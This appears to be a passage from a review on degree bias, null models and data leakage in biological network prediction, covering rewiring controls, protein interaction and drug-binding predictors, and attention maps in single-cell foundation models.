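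Researchers have also used rewiring to test methods that look for disease modules, groups of connected proteins involved in a disease. *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow* ran several methods on real and rewired networks and compared the resulting modules. For most methods the overlap was below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas removing one known disease gene from the input left an overlap above 0.9. The study concludes that none of the methods relies on degree alone.

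This is weaker evidence than a difference in performance. A method can choose different proteins on a rewired network without having chosen better ones on the real network. An earlier study that the article cites found that most such methods gave results on real networks that were no more biologically meaningful than those on rewired networks. Both findings can be true. (Others go further and retrain the predictor on rewired data, as the next section describes.)

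### Well-studied proteins

All these methods measure how much degree contributes to a score. Whether that contribution is a mistake depends on what degree represents.

If a protein has many recorded links only because laboratories have tested it often, its degree is an artefact. Blumenthal and colleagues, whose simulation produced hubs from false positives alone, also asked how accurate experiments would have to be for the recorded degrees to reflect the true ones. They simulated laboratories studying two kinds of protein network, one with strong hubs and one with fairly equal degrees. Above a false-positive rate of between about 0.6% and 2.5%, depending on how many studies had to agree on a link, the recorded degrees could not be used to tell the two kinds of network apart. Estimates of the false-positive rate in real experiments of this type range from 10% to 40%.

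The team also corrected for study bias by dividing each protein's degree by the number of times it had served as bait, or by using data from a single systematic screen. Before correction, the 50 largest hubs included unusually many proteins linked to cancer and other diseases. After either of these corrections, the top hubs had no significant association with any disease. When the team instead ignored the links that proteins gained as bait, a weaker association with diseases of the nervous system remained, probably because of the chaperones among those hubs.

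In *HINT*, an earlier database of protein interactions, disease genes also tended not to be hubs in the network built from large-scale experiments. A program that predicts disease genes by favouring hubs could therefore do well on networks built from the literature partly because the links and the disease labels reflect the same research interests. But the three corrections by Blumenthal and colleagues produced different lists of hubs, and the team says it cannot prove that any correction removes every bias.

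### Genes with many functions

Predictions based on degree can also be accurate but uninformative. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2011) studied programs that predict a gene's function from the functions of its neighbours in a network. Some genes have many known functions, and a program that ranks those genes first for every function will often be right.

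They ranked all human genes once, essentially by number of known functions, and used that ranking to predict membership in each of 10,127 functional groups. The average AUROC was 0.90. They stress that this is circular, because the ranking comes from the annotations it predicts. The result shows how well a single generic ranking could perform, and so how much a program would gain from any data that resembled it.

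Genes with more functions tend to have more recorded partners, so degree partly reflects how many functions a gene has. Ranking genes by their degree in a protein interaction network gave an average AUROC of 0.63 across the functional groups. GeneMANIA, a well-regarded prediction program that used the whole network, reached 0.70. Degree alone thus achieved about two-thirds of GeneMANIA's improvement over chance. The two methods also tended to do well on the same groups, with a correlation of 0.95 between their scores.

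An overall average can hide real successes, so Gillis and Pavlidis built a separate null model for each of two groups. They generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its degree and checked how often the program did as well on them as on the real network. The program had an AUROC of 0.78 for one group, but it did as well on about 3.5% of the random networks. Its AUROC for the other group was only 0.67, but this was better evidence that the links mattered, because the program did as well on fewer than one random network in a thousand.

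The fixed list also beat GeneMANIA at predicting genes for four diseases:

| Disease | Fixed list of multifunctional genes | GeneMANIA |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Autism | 0.71 | 0.67 |

A doctor could not use the list to tell a gene for Alzheimer's from a gene for autism, because it gives the same answer for both. Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, call such predictions true "but not very helpful". They would be unhelpful even if every recorded link were correct. Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether the top genes really have more functions or have only attracted more research.

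### Hubs that cells depend on

The main reply is that some hubs are biologically central, so a method that favours them has found something real. The best-known evidence comes from essential genes, which a cell cannot survive without. *Towards the identification of essential genes* reports that 42% of the proteins in the top 5% by degree were essential, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008) note in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential* that many independent studies had confirmed the correlation between degree and essentiality, but reject several proposed explanations for it.

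Study bias could produce this pattern too. Small laboratory experiments tend to focus on essential genes, which then accumulate recorded links. One group of critics found that the pattern disappeared in systematic screens, but others replied that those screens were too unreliable and incomplete to settle the matter. The same uncertainty applies to the third test by Zietz and colleagues, where degree failed to transfer from the literature to systematic screens.

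Rewiring cannot show whether a protein's high degree comes from real interactions or false positives, because it preserves degree in both cases. A chaperone with 300 real partners and a cancer protein with 300 false positives both keep 300 links in every rewired network. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as how often each protein was used as bait.

Zietz and colleagues propose two uses for the edge prior. Researchers can treat it as a starting probability and update it with other evidence if they consider degree a legitimate clue, or use it to adjust a method's scores if they consider degree a nuisance. In *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) recommend reporting performance separately for nodes of different degree, but warn that this can reveal a bias and does not remove it.

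### Null models that remove the effect

A null model that fixes degree is the wrong control for a study of hubs themselves. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a statistical test for whether a network has unusually central nodes. The test uses the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which nodes are linked. It is never smaller than the square root of the highest degree, so a large hub raises it. The p-value is the share of random networks whose spectral radius is at least as large as the real network's.

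The team built 20 artificial networks with obvious hubs and 20 without. When the random networks used for comparison matched only the number of nodes and links, the test detected all 20 networks with hubs and raised one false alarm. When the random networks came from degree-preserving rewiring, the test detected at most one of the 20 and again raised one false alarm.

Wu and colleagues expected the low detection rate because the rewired networks contain the same hubs that the test is meant to find. For example, a star network has the most obvious hub possible, since one central node links to all the others and there are no other links. It has no valid swap, so every "random" network is the original star. All of them have the same spectral radius, and the p-value is 1.

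The choice of null model also mattered on 55 real networks, which have no known right answers. The test found a central structure in 52 of them with the loose null model and in 31 with rewiring, which is stricter. Some networks passed only with rewiring, so the 31 are not a subset of the 52.

Even two versions of the same null model can give different results. Another common randomisation method cuts every link in half, joins the halves at random, then deletes self-links and merges duplicates. This removes some links and can lower the spectral radius of the random networks. With this version, the test was positive for a central structure in all 20 networks with hubs and all 20 without.

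Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, found equally large differences in genome data. They asked which pairs among 66 organisms share more gene families than chance would predict. There are 2,145 possible pairs, and the number that passed depended on the null model:

| What the null model preserves | Significant pairs |
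|---|---|
| Exact degrees of organisms and gene families | 882 |
| Both sets of degrees, but only on average | 604 |
| Average degrees of organisms only | 2,021 |
| Exact degrees of organisms only | 2,067 |

The last two null models treat all gene families as equally common, but some occur in almost every organism, so any two organisms share many families by chance. Ignoring this makes ordinary overlaps look remarkable. Preserving degrees only on average makes the random overlaps vary more, so a real overlap has to be larger to stand out. In a network of recipes and ingredients, where the recipes were of similar size, ignoring the differences in size did not add any significant pairs.

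Some researchers require a result to pass every null model they can think of. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) includes such a rule, comparing each result with the highest threshold from any of its null models. This protects well against false discoveries, but if one of the null models holds each node's degree fixed, an effect that consists of differences in node degree is very unlikely to pass, even if it is real.

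Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks to detect the direction of motion, some with the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system and others with random wiring. At first the fly's wiring seemed much better, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps compared with 0.698 for random wiring. But both networks had started from settings already trained on the fly's wiring. When they started from the same random settings, the difference in error disappeared.

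The fly's wiring still produced slightly lower activity, which might mean greater efficiency. That advantage also disappeared when Dhiman replaced the random wiring with degree-preserving rewiring. The fly's degrees, rather than its specific connections, may keep activity low. This would still be an effect of biology, since degrees are part of the wiring.

Dhiman's rewiring also left at least two-thirds of the original links in place. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each changing two links, in a network with about 1.5 million links that could move. The rewired networks may have matched the fly's activity because they had the same degrees, or because they still had most of the same links.

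## Protein interaction predictors trained on scrambled networks

Researchers can also train a predictor on a rewired network, which keeps each protein's degree but not its partners, and then test it on real links. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) ran this test on deep-learning predictors. Developers of such predictors typically report accuracies of 95 to 99%.

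The programs take the amino-acid sequences of two proteins and predict whether the proteins interact. The team doubted the reported accuracies because proteins bind through their three-dimensional shapes, and predicting even one protein's shape from its sequence had required AlphaFold2, a far more complex system. The team reviewed 32 published methods and found public code for only 12. They chose six reproducible deep-learning models that use only sequences and ran them on seven common datasets, two of yeast proteins and five of human proteins.

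### Binding patterns, degree or similarity

Bernett and colleagues considered three explanations for the high accuracies:

- Binding patterns: the model recognises features of the two sequences, such as matching binding sites, that allow the proteins to interact.
- Degree: the model learns how often each protein interacts in the training data, and predicts an interaction when the proteins are ones that usually do.
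- Similarity: the model finds training proteins that resemble the two in question and copies the answer for them.

Most developers had assumed, at least implicitly, that their models detected binding patterns. The team suspected degree and similarity.

The degree shortcut differs slightly from the one in the earlier sections because these models train on non-interacting pairs as well as interacting ones. They can use a protein's degree ratio, which is the share of its training pairs that interact. A protein with nine interacting pairs and one non-interacting pair has a ratio of 0.9, and a model that always predicts "interacts" for it will usually be right.

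### How far degree could go on one dataset

HUANG is a dataset of 6,690 human protein pairs, half of them interacting. Four of the reviewed methods had been tested on it, with a median reported accuracy of 98.43%. Most of its proteins occur only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones, so their degree ratios are 1 or 0.

Developers usually split such a dataset at random, with 80% of the pairs for training and 20% for testing. This separates the pairs but not the proteins, and most proteins end up on both sides. In HUANG, 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the non-interacting ones involve a protein whose training record points strongly to the right answer. Suppose a model gets all of those pairs right and guesses on the rest:

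- pairs settled by degree: (87% + 86%) / 2 = 86.5%;
- correct guesses on the remaining 13.5%: 6.75%;
- total accuracy: 93.25%.

The same calculation gives 95.5% for PAN, a larger human dataset where the two shares are 92% and 90%. The third dataset, RICHOUX-STRICT, has no hubs in its test set. Its shares are 40% and 51%, which gives a predicted accuracy of 72.75%. On all three datasets, most of the methods Bernett and colleagues ran scored close to the prediction. The low figure for RICHOUX-STRICT makes the agreement more convincing, because there is no obvious reason why a model that recognised binding sites would do so much worse there.

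### Retraining on rewired links

The calculation shows that degree alone could produce the scores. To test whether the models could learn degree, the team rewired the interacting pairs in the training data and left the test data unchanged. The rewiring links two proteins with a probability equal to the product of their degrees divided by the sum of all degrees, which preserves each protein's degree only on average.

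Accuracy fell only slightly. The deep-learning models still reached up to 97% after training on biologically meaningless interactions, and simple baselines reached up to 89%. Scores were highest on HUANG and PAN. Repeating the calculation above for the rewired versions of those two datasets gives 93% and 94.5%. The best models scored higher, probably because they also picked up weaker tendencies in proteins with mixed records.

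Degree may not explain all the performance that remained after rewiring. HUANG draws its non-interacting pairs from proteins found in different parts of the cell, a common practice that makes the task easier. Rewiring the interacting pairs does not change this, so a model could still have benefited from inferring each protein's location. But two baselines that use only the network, without sequences, also scored close to the degree prediction on the original HUANG and PAN.

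SPRINT, a program that looks for stretches of sequence shared with known interacting pairs, produced a stranger result. The team did not expect it to benefit from degree, yet on large rewired datasets it reached an area under the precision-recall curve (a metric related to AUROC that focuses on the positives) as high as 0.84. They say they cannot fully explain this. A protein with many training links may give SPRINT more chances to find a match, which would be an indirect effect of degree.

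To test the similarity explanation, the team also trained a baseline that described each protein only by how similar its sequence was to every other protein's. The baseline was a random forest, a standard method in which many decision trees vote. On the larger datasets it did about as well as most of the deep-learning models, and it ran on an ordinary processor in a fraction of the time.

### Splitting proteins instead of pairs

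When the same protein, or a close relative, appears in both the training and test data, a model can use what it memorised about that protein. This is a form of data leakage, where information from the training data makes the test easier than a new case would be. To remove it, Bernett and colleagues split the human proteins into two groups, of 10,481 and 9,872, with as little sequence similarity between them as possible. They trained each model on pairs within one group and tested it on pairs within the other.

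Every method fell to chance or close to it. The split had also roughly halved the training data, but this did not cause the drop. The team ran a second version with about as many training pairs as the first, each made of one protein from each group. The test proteins could then appear in training, though never with the same partner, and the scores were excellent again.

The experiment shows that the models learned nothing about binding general enough to carry over to unfamiliar proteins. This is slightly weaker than the paper's conclusion that the models use only similarity and degree. A model could have learned how one family of proteins binds to another and still fail a test that contained no members of either family.

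### Pairs with one or both proteins unseen

Biologists had known about the problem for over a decade. In 2012, Park and Marcotte, in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs into three classes based on whether the training data contains both molecules (C1), only one (C2), or neither (C3). They tested seven methods for predicting protein interactions and found that performance differed significantly between the classes.

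Random splitting produces almost only C1 pairs. They made up more than 99% of the test sets that Park and Marcotte generated this way, but only 19.2% of all possible pairs of human proteins, with C2 pairs making up 49.2% and C3 pairs 31.6%. These shares follow from the proportion of proteins that have a well-supported interaction on record. If that proportion is 43.8%, the chance that both proteins in a random pair have one is 0.438², or 19.2% (C1), and the chance that neither does is 0.562², or 31.6% (C3). A random split therefore measures performance on the best-studied fifth of possible pairs.

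On Park and Marcotte's yeast data, a method described in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (2016) had an AUROC of 0.82 both in ordinary cross-validation and on C1 pairs. Its AUROC was only 0.62 on C2 pairs and 0.61 on C3 pairs.

### A random forest fed noise

Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Negative sampling strategies impact the prediction of scale-free biomolecular network interactions*, used a simpler control than rewiring. They replaced each molecule's real features with a list of random numbers and trained a random forest on pairs of these lists. The numbers contain no biological information, but each molecule keeps the same list throughout, so the list identifies it. The forest can therefore learn which molecules appear often among the interacting pairs.

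On NPInter, a dataset of interactions between proteins and long non-coding RNAs (RNAs that do not encode proteins), the noise-fed forest reached an AUROC of 0.993. A forest given real sequence features also scored 0.993, and a deep network scored 0.994. The scores were this high because degree almost separated the interacting pairs from the randomly drawn negatives. The two molecules' degrees added up to more than 8 in 98.9% of the interacting pairs and to less than 8 in 96.1% of the negatives. A rule that checked only whether the sum exceeded 8 would be right about 97.5% of the time.

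The effect was less extreme on protein–protein data. On four such datasets, the noise-fed forest scored between 0.815 and 0.930 and the deep network between 0.874 and 0.971, so the sequences added some predictive value even under the standard test.

On C3 pairs, where both molecules are new, the forest given random numbers as features scored close to chance. It had to, because a new molecule's random numbers are unrelated to anything in its training data. The result is still a useful check, since a higher score would have meant that information had leaked between the training and test sets. Both models that used real molecular features also got worse from C1 to C2 and from C2 to C3.

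Li and colleagues then changed the training negatives. For each interacting pair, they chose a non-interacting pair whose degrees had the same sum, or the nearest available. The table gives each model's AUROC after training with random negatives and after training with these balanced ones.

| Dataset | Interactions | Noise-fed forest | Forest with real features | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
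| NPInter | RNA–protein | 0.993 → 0.548 | 0.993 → 0.624 | 0.994 → 0.862 |
| RAID | RNA–protein | 0.997 → 0.764 | 0.995 → 0.770 | 0.995 → 0.617 |
| InBioMap | Protein–protein | 0.930 → 0.828 | 0.936 → 0.858 | 0.971 → 0.924 |
| STRING | Protein–protein | 0.844 → 0.693 | 0.862 → 0.774 | 0.935 → 0.889 |
| BioGRID | Protein–protein | 0.815 → 0.689 | 0.857 → 0.743 | 0.874 → 0.767 |
| HuRI | Protein–protein | 0.865 → 0.759 | 0.892 → 0.797 | 0.904 → 0.782 |
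| DrugBank | Drug–protein | 0.808 → 0.494 | 0.888 → 0.825 | 0.894 → 0.821 |
| DrugCentral | Drug–protein | 0.864 → 0.622 | 0.920 → 0.852 | 0.934 → 0.859 |

Every model got worse on every dataset, but the noise-fed forest's average fell most, from 0.89 to 0.67, while the deep network's fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The gap between them, which is roughly what the real features contribute, grew from 0.05 to 0.14. With random negatives, degree had predicted interactions so well that the features' contribution was barely visible. That contribution also varied between datasets. On DrugBank, the noise-fed forest dropped to chance while the forest with real features still scored 0.825. On RAID, the deep network scored below the noise-fed forest.

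These figures come from a test that still contained the shortcut. Li and colleagues balanced only the training negatives and kept drawing the test negatives at random, so degree would still have helped on the test, and the models scored lower partly because they had stopped using it. Aiyappa and colleagues, by contrast, had corrected the test pairs. Li and colleagues accept that the lower scores are a real loss for anyone who regards degree as legitimate information.

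The balancing also seems to have been incomplete, because the random forest trained on noise still scored 0.828 on InBioMap. Matching pairs by the sum of their degrees treats a pair with degrees of 99 and 1 the same as a pair with degrees of 50 and 50, so a given protein may still occur mostly among the positives or mostly among the negatives. Because the noise features identify individual proteins, they may also let the forest learn which groups of proteins tend to link to each other, which is information about the network but not about degree.

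### Drugs and measured negatives

The negatives discussed so far were pairs that nobody had recorded as interacting. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind* that the shortcut remains even when the negatives have been tested experimentally. They studied BindingDB, a database of laboratory measurements of how strongly ligands (small molecules such as drugs) bind to proteins. Strong binding counts as a positive and weak binding as a negative.

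Of the 10,416 ligands in the data, 92% had only positive records or only negative ones. Proteins and ligands with more records also tended to bind more strongly, perhaps because chemists keep testing molecules that have already given results. A predictor could therefore do well by learning each molecule's history of positive and negative results.

DeepPurpose, a deep-learning program for this task, reached an AUROC of 0.86. A model given only the number of positive and negative records for each molecule, with no chemical information, also reached 0.86. DeepPurpose's predictions for a protein had a 0.94 correlation with the protein's degree ratio. The team then randomly reassigned the chemical structures and amino-acid sequences, so that each molecule kept its records but had the wrong structure. DeepPurpose still scored 0.84, because a wrong structure can identify a molecule as well as random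 numbers can.

When both the ligand and the protein were new, DeepPurpose scored 0.61 and the degree-only model 0.50. MolTrans, a later program with a more elaborate representation of molecules, had an AUROC of 0.952 on familiar molecules and 0.572 on new ones. It was a large improvement over DeepPurpose on the usual test, but the improvement did not extend to new molecules.

Chatterjee and colleagues also built a program, AI-Bind, to reduce the problem. It learns to represent molecules from much larger collections without binding data, including 19.9 million chemical compounds. It also trains on extra negatives, which are pairs of ligands and proteins at least seven steps apart in the network of known binding, so that each molecule has both positive and negative examples. AI-Bind scored 0.75 on pairs of new molecules, compared with 0.646 for DeepPurpose on the same data.

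That is a real gain over DeepPurpose, but 0.75 may overstate how well the program predicts binding. Many of the test negatives were pairs at least eleven steps apart, which may differ from binding pairs in ways that are easy to see from their structures, such as belonging to rarely studied families. Comparison with the degree-only model would not reveal such a cue, because that model always scores 0.50 on new molecules.

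### Predictions for familiar proteins

A biologist looking for further partners of well-studied proteins will mostly consider C1 pairs, and may not need a program that works on unfamiliar proteins. Park and Marcotte concede that ordinary cross-validation "may be just fine" for that purpose, provided the developers state the limitation. Bernett and colleagues likewise say that predictions are already very accurate for proteins that are in the training data or resemble ones that are.

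This defence works only in part, because a high score on C1 pairs can come from knowing which proteins interact a lot. That knowledge helps little in choosing between candidate partners for a particular protein. Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction*. They had earlier built a baseline that learns only the share of interacting pairs for each protein, and it was competitive with more complex models. In one of the two datasets they examined, 94.4% of the proteins had only interacting or only non-interacting pairs. In the other, a yeast dataset, GUO, that developers still use widely, the figure was 14.26%, although many more proteins had pairs skewed towards one kind.

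They then proposed a version of the Matthews correlation that measures performance protein by protein. On GUO, with an ordinary random split, models scored much lower on this measure than on the usual one. These per-protein scores were about as low as the usual scores for new test proteins, and per-protein scores for new proteins were lower still. So even for familiar proteins, the models had learned less about specific partners than their headline scores suggested. Developers can apply the measure to a random split without rebuilding their datasets.

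### What newer predictors achieve

Bernett and colleagues published a stricter dataset for future work. It divides human proteins into separate training, validation and test groups with little sequence similarity between them, and draws its negatives by the degree-matching procedure Aiyappa and colleagues used. The best method in their study, Topsy-Turvy, had an accuracy of only 56% on this dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

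Since then accuracy has risen to about 65%. In *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) traced the improvement to the newer models' use of input from ESM-2, a protein language model that learns from a very large set of protein sequences and turns each protein into a list of numbers. When the team gave ESM-2 inputs to an older model that had been near chance, its accuracy rose to 63.3%. The best of the seven models they compared, TUnA, reached 64.5%. More elaborate designs added little, and a fairly simple network was almost as accurate as the complex ones while training about 13 times faster.

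Reim and colleagues suspect that 65% is close to the limit for models that rely on ESM-2 alone. They mention one approach that combines protein data with text and reaches 68%. But descriptions of a protein may include what it binds to, so text could bring back some of the leakage the dataset was meant to remove. *PLM-interact*, a 2025 extension of protein language models that processes both proteins together, matched TUnA's AUROC of 0.70 on the same dataset and found more of the true interactions at the standard threshold.

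Even the 65% may partly reflect leftover similarity between the parts of the Bernett dataset. An *Addendum* (2026) to a paper on DataSAIL, a program that splits datasets to limit leakage, measured that similarity. On a scale where lower is better, the published split scored 0.3642 and DataSAIL's split of the same data scored 0.0465. Retraining TUnA on DataSAIL's split would show how much of its 15-point lead over guessing depends on the extra similarity in the published one.

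Developers still publish results from the older tests. *PRING* (2025), which introduces a benchmark with no proteins shared between training and test, lists eight benchmarks from 2008 to 2021, including GUO, HUANG and PAN, and marks none of them as free of leakage. *ESM2_AMP*, a 2025 predictor, has a reported cross-validation accuracy of about 98% on PAN, where degree alone could account for 95.5%.

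Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Cross-Attention Network for Hierarchical Feature Fusion in Protein-Protein Interaction Prediction*, report 98.63% on GUO. They acknowledge that their random split may leak the identity of proteins, so they also ran their model on the Bernett dataset. But they had used GUO to choose the language model, the distance at which two parts of a protein count as touching, and the number of attention heads. If memorising proteins raises scores on GUO, those choices may have made the model better at memorising.

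The review *Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) calls progress in the field slow and recommends test sets made of interactions not yet deposited in public databases. CASP, a regular competition in protein structure prediction, has long used a similar system. Such test sets would stop models from memorising the test pairs but would not remove the degree shortcut, because laboratories are likely to find many of the new interactions among proteins they already study. The organisers would therefore still have to report C1, C2 and C3 pairs separately.

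## Attention maps in single-cell models

Biologists also look inside neural networks for evidence of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested this practice on two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, using several of the controls described above. Geneformer's attention map predicted which genes respond when a laboratory suppresses another gene, but only about as well as a simple correlation. A statistic that ignores which gene was suppressed did much better.

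### From cells to maps

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, but they learn from gene expression in individual cells instead of text. A gene's expression is roughly how much RNA it is producing. Geneformer receives a list of a cell's genes sorted by expression, and scGPT receives the genes with their expression values. In training, each model learns to fill in hidden parts of the data. According to *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, the original Geneformer learned from about 30 million cells.

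Each layer of a transformer updates the model's description of every gene by mixing in information from other genes, in proportions set by the attention weights. If gene A's weights are 0.7 for gene B and 0.1 each for C, D and E, then B contributes most to A's new description. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. The version of Geneformer in this study has 18 layers of 18 heads, or 324 in all. To make an attention map, researchers average the weights over many cells and often over heads, as *scPRINT* describes for Geneformer. The map is a table with a score for every pair of genes.

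Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. The level of a transcription factor helps predict the level of the genes it controls, so a well-trained model might give it a high attention weight. Surveys such as *Foundation models in omics research* therefore describe attention weights as a way to infer regulatory networks.

But other clues would help the model too. The expression of two genes controlled by the same transcription factor rises and falls together, although neither gene regulates the other. A gene whose expression varies widely between cells can reveal the cell's type, which helps predict the expression of many other genes.

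### Predicting the response to a knockdown

Kendiukhov compared the maps with experiments in which a laboratory had reduced the activity of one gene at a time (a knockdown) and recorded which other genes changed. The main experiments used K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. For each of 280 knockdowns, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score with the suppressed gene, then computed an AUROC, counting the genes that responded as positives. The 280 AUROCs were then averaged.

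Attention weights from layer 13 scored 0.704. Kendiukhov had chosen that layer beforehand because it did best on brain cells. The ordinary correlation between two genes' expression scored 0.703, so training on millions of cells had given attention no real advantage over it.

On a set of 151 knockdowns, the variance of a gene's expression across cells scored 0.881, while correlation scored 0.696. Two other gene-level baselines, average expression and the share of cells in which the gene goes undetected, also scored above 0.8.

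Ranking genes by variance gives the same order for every knockdown, much like the fixed list of multifunctional genes that outperformed GeneMANIA. The ranking works because some genes are more likely to show a detectable change whichever gene is knocked down, a property Kendiukhov calls susceptibility.

### What attention adds to gene features

Attention might still be right about the genes that variance gets wrong. The incremental-value test checks this in four steps:

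1. List every combination of a knockdown and another gene. With 280 knockdowns and 1,999 genes, there are 559,720 pairs, and the gene responded in 2.8% of them.
2. Train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the response from the three gene features alone. Train it on four-fifths of the knockdowns and test it on the rest, rotating until every knockdown has been in the test set. The AUROC was 0.895.
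3. Repeat this with the attention score as a fourth feature. The AUROC changed by −0.0004.
4. Resample the data to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.001 to 0.

The change can be negative because a useless feature adds a little noise to the predictions.

Attention can score 0.704 alone and still add nothing to the regression if it only repeats information in the other features. For example, if every gene's highest attention weights fall on the same highly variable genes, attention ranks the candidates in nearly the same order for every knockdown, and the regression already has that order from variance.

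Kendiukhov also tested the classifier on genes it had not seen in training, and replaced the regression with boosted decision trees, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Attention still added almost nothing. Kendiukhov cites the large number of pairs as evidence that the test could detect a very small gain. Pairs from the same knockdown are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 559,720, but the narrow interval still makes a sizeable gain unlikely.

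To check that the test could find a real signal, Kendiukhov simulated cells with known regulatory links. Adding the pair scores then raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. This check was fairly easy to pass, because the simulation made variance useless as a predictor and left plenty of room for improvement. The result does not show how weak a signal the test could detect when gene features already score 0.895.

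The same analysis on RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina, gave a different ranking but the same conclusion:

| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene features together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change from adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

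Attention clearly beat correlation in RPE1 cells but added nothing to the gene features, so it was apparently a better proxy for susceptibility. The choice of layer explains part of the difference between the cell lines, because the RPE1 figure uses layer 15, where attention also beat correlation in K562 cells (0.743 against 0.703). In a K562 experiment that raised gene activity instead of reducing it, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

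Propensity matching is another way to remove the effect of gene features. A regression uses those features to estimate each gene's chance of responding, and each responding gene is then compared with five non-responding genes with similar estimates. In K562 cells, attention's AUROC fell to 0.609 after matching, and adding attention to the gene features still made no difference.

Those two results are hard to reconcile. If matching had made the gene features useless, a signal that scored 0.609 should have improved on them. Either the matching was incomplete, or the regression, which pools all the knockdowns, missed a difference that exists within each one. In RPE1 cells, the matched score was only 0.568.

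### Recovering known regulation

Predicting the response to a knockdown is different from identifying direct regulation. A transcription factor may directly regulate a gene whose expression barely changes after a knockdown, because other regulators compensate. A gene may also respond through a long chain of intermediate genes. So attention could contain information about direct regulation and still fail the knockdown test.

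Kendiukhov therefore also compared the maps with TRRUST, a database of known transcription factors and their targets. In K562 cells, Geneformer's attention recovered these pairs best in layer 15, with an AUROC of 0.75, and protein-protein interactions best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.64. So the maps do contain biological structure, although Kendiukhov calls this layer-by-layer comparison exploratory.

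Residualisation measures how much of that success could come from gene features. The researcher fits a model to predict each pair's attention score from the expression features, subtracts the prediction, and tests what is left. For layer 13, the AUROC on TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. The subtraction may also remove some real biology. For example, if transcription factors mostly control highly variable genes, variance is partly a sign of regulation.

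Controlling for correlation between the two genes gave nearly the opposite result, and 97% of the association between attention and known regulation remained. The main confound therefore seems to be the properties of single genes, not their co-expression. This fits poorly with the title of the study's February preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026). The published title refers to gene-level features instead.

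Degree is a possible shortcut here too, because TRRUST lists many targets for some transcription factors and few for others. Kendiukhov compared the real pairs with shuffled pairs that preserved degree. The real pairs gave an AUROC of 0.76 and the shuffled pairs gave 0.69, so degree could account for 0.19 of the 0.26 advantage over chance. The published article cites these figures while discussing attention, but the preprint's supplement lists them under correlation. For attention, the real pairs gave about 0.66 and the shuffled pairs gave 0.63, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests).

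Kendiukhov also proposes making separate maps for groups of similar cells and reports up to 1.85 times better recovery of known pairs in brain data. The preprint's supplement gives the same ratio for simulated data. With real Geneformer attention from brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.06, and layer 13, the best layer, did not improve.

### Switching off heads

The tests so far compare scores without showing which parts of the model matter. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's heads by how well each recovered TRRUST pairs, ablated the top-ranked heads by setting their output to zero, and repeated the knockdown test. If those heads were essential to the predictions, the score should have fallen.

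Removing the top 5, 10 or 20 heads hardly changed the AUROC, which stayed at 0.703 or 0.704. Removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, which was not a significant change, but removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. The article concludes that the supposed regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

However, the random control was inconsistent. In Kendiukhov's full list of tests, removing 10 random heads lowered the score by 0.003, removing 20 lowered it by 0.007, and removing 50 lowered it by only 0.0002.

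The order of the layers may explain much of the result. The baseline score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13, and changes to later layers cannot affect attention weights that the model has already computed. Switching off every head in layer 14 did not change the score. Disabling the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 did not change it either, and these blocks come after attention within each layer. Disabling the feed-forward block in layer 8 did change the score.

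This pattern suggests that the test read its scores from layer 13. If so, it could not detect the contribution of any head in layer 13 or later, including those in the layers that recovered TRRUST pairs best. Random heads would mostly come from earlier layers, where removing them can change the scores. Kendiukhov confirmed that the interventions changed the model's internal activity and final output, but removing a late head can change both without affecting layer 13.

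A separate ablation of scGPT is more informative. It measured how well the model's attention recovered TRRUST pairs after the removal of 20 heads:

| Tissue | Drop without the top 20 heads | Average drop without 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 |

The top heads mattered less than random ones in two tissues and more in the third. The drops for random heads varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.054, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. It provides no evidence that a small group of heads holds most of the information about regulation.

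### Looking beyond attention

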